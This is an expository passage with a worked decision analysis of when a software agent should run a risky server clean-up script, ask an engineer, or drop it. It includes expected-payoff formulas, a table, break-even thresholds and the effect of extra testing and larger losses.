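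A small deferral decision shows how designers can use this kind of analysis. A software agent wants to run a clean-up script on a company's server. The script is worth +1 if it works and −20 if it is faulty, and the prior probability of a fault is p. The agent can run the script, drop it for a payoff of 0, or ask an engineer, who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Asking costs 0.05. The expected payoffs are:

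- running the script: (1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p
- asking: 0.95(1 − p) − 0.05 × 20p − 0.05 = 0.90 − 1.95p

| p | Run | Ask | Drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 | Run |
| 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0 | Run |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0 | Ask |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.71 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −9.50 | −0.08 | 0 | Drop |

The agent's best action changes at p = 0.10/19.05, or about 0.52%, and again at p = 0.90/1.95, or about 46%. If the experts' estimates range from 2% to 10%, the agent should ask no matter which expert is right, so the designers don't need to refine the prior further. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 2%, the best action depends on the prior. Asking is then the safer choice, because if the true figure is 0.1%, asking loses only 0.08, but if it is 2%, running the script without asking loses 0.28.

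The designers could also collect more data. Suppose each test on a copy of the server has a 10% chance of revealing a fault if there is one. Thirteen clean tests would reduce a prior of 2% to just below the 0.52% threshold. But if the fault appears only on the real server, clean tests are equally likely with or without it, and p stays at 2% no matter how many tests the designers run.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a faulty script would cause a loss of 200 instead of 20, the agent should start asking when p reaches about 0.05%, a tenth of the previous threshold. An expert who has seen a thousand clean-up scripts could probably tell whether p is nearer 0.1% or 2%, but would find it much harder to tell 0.01% from 0.1%.
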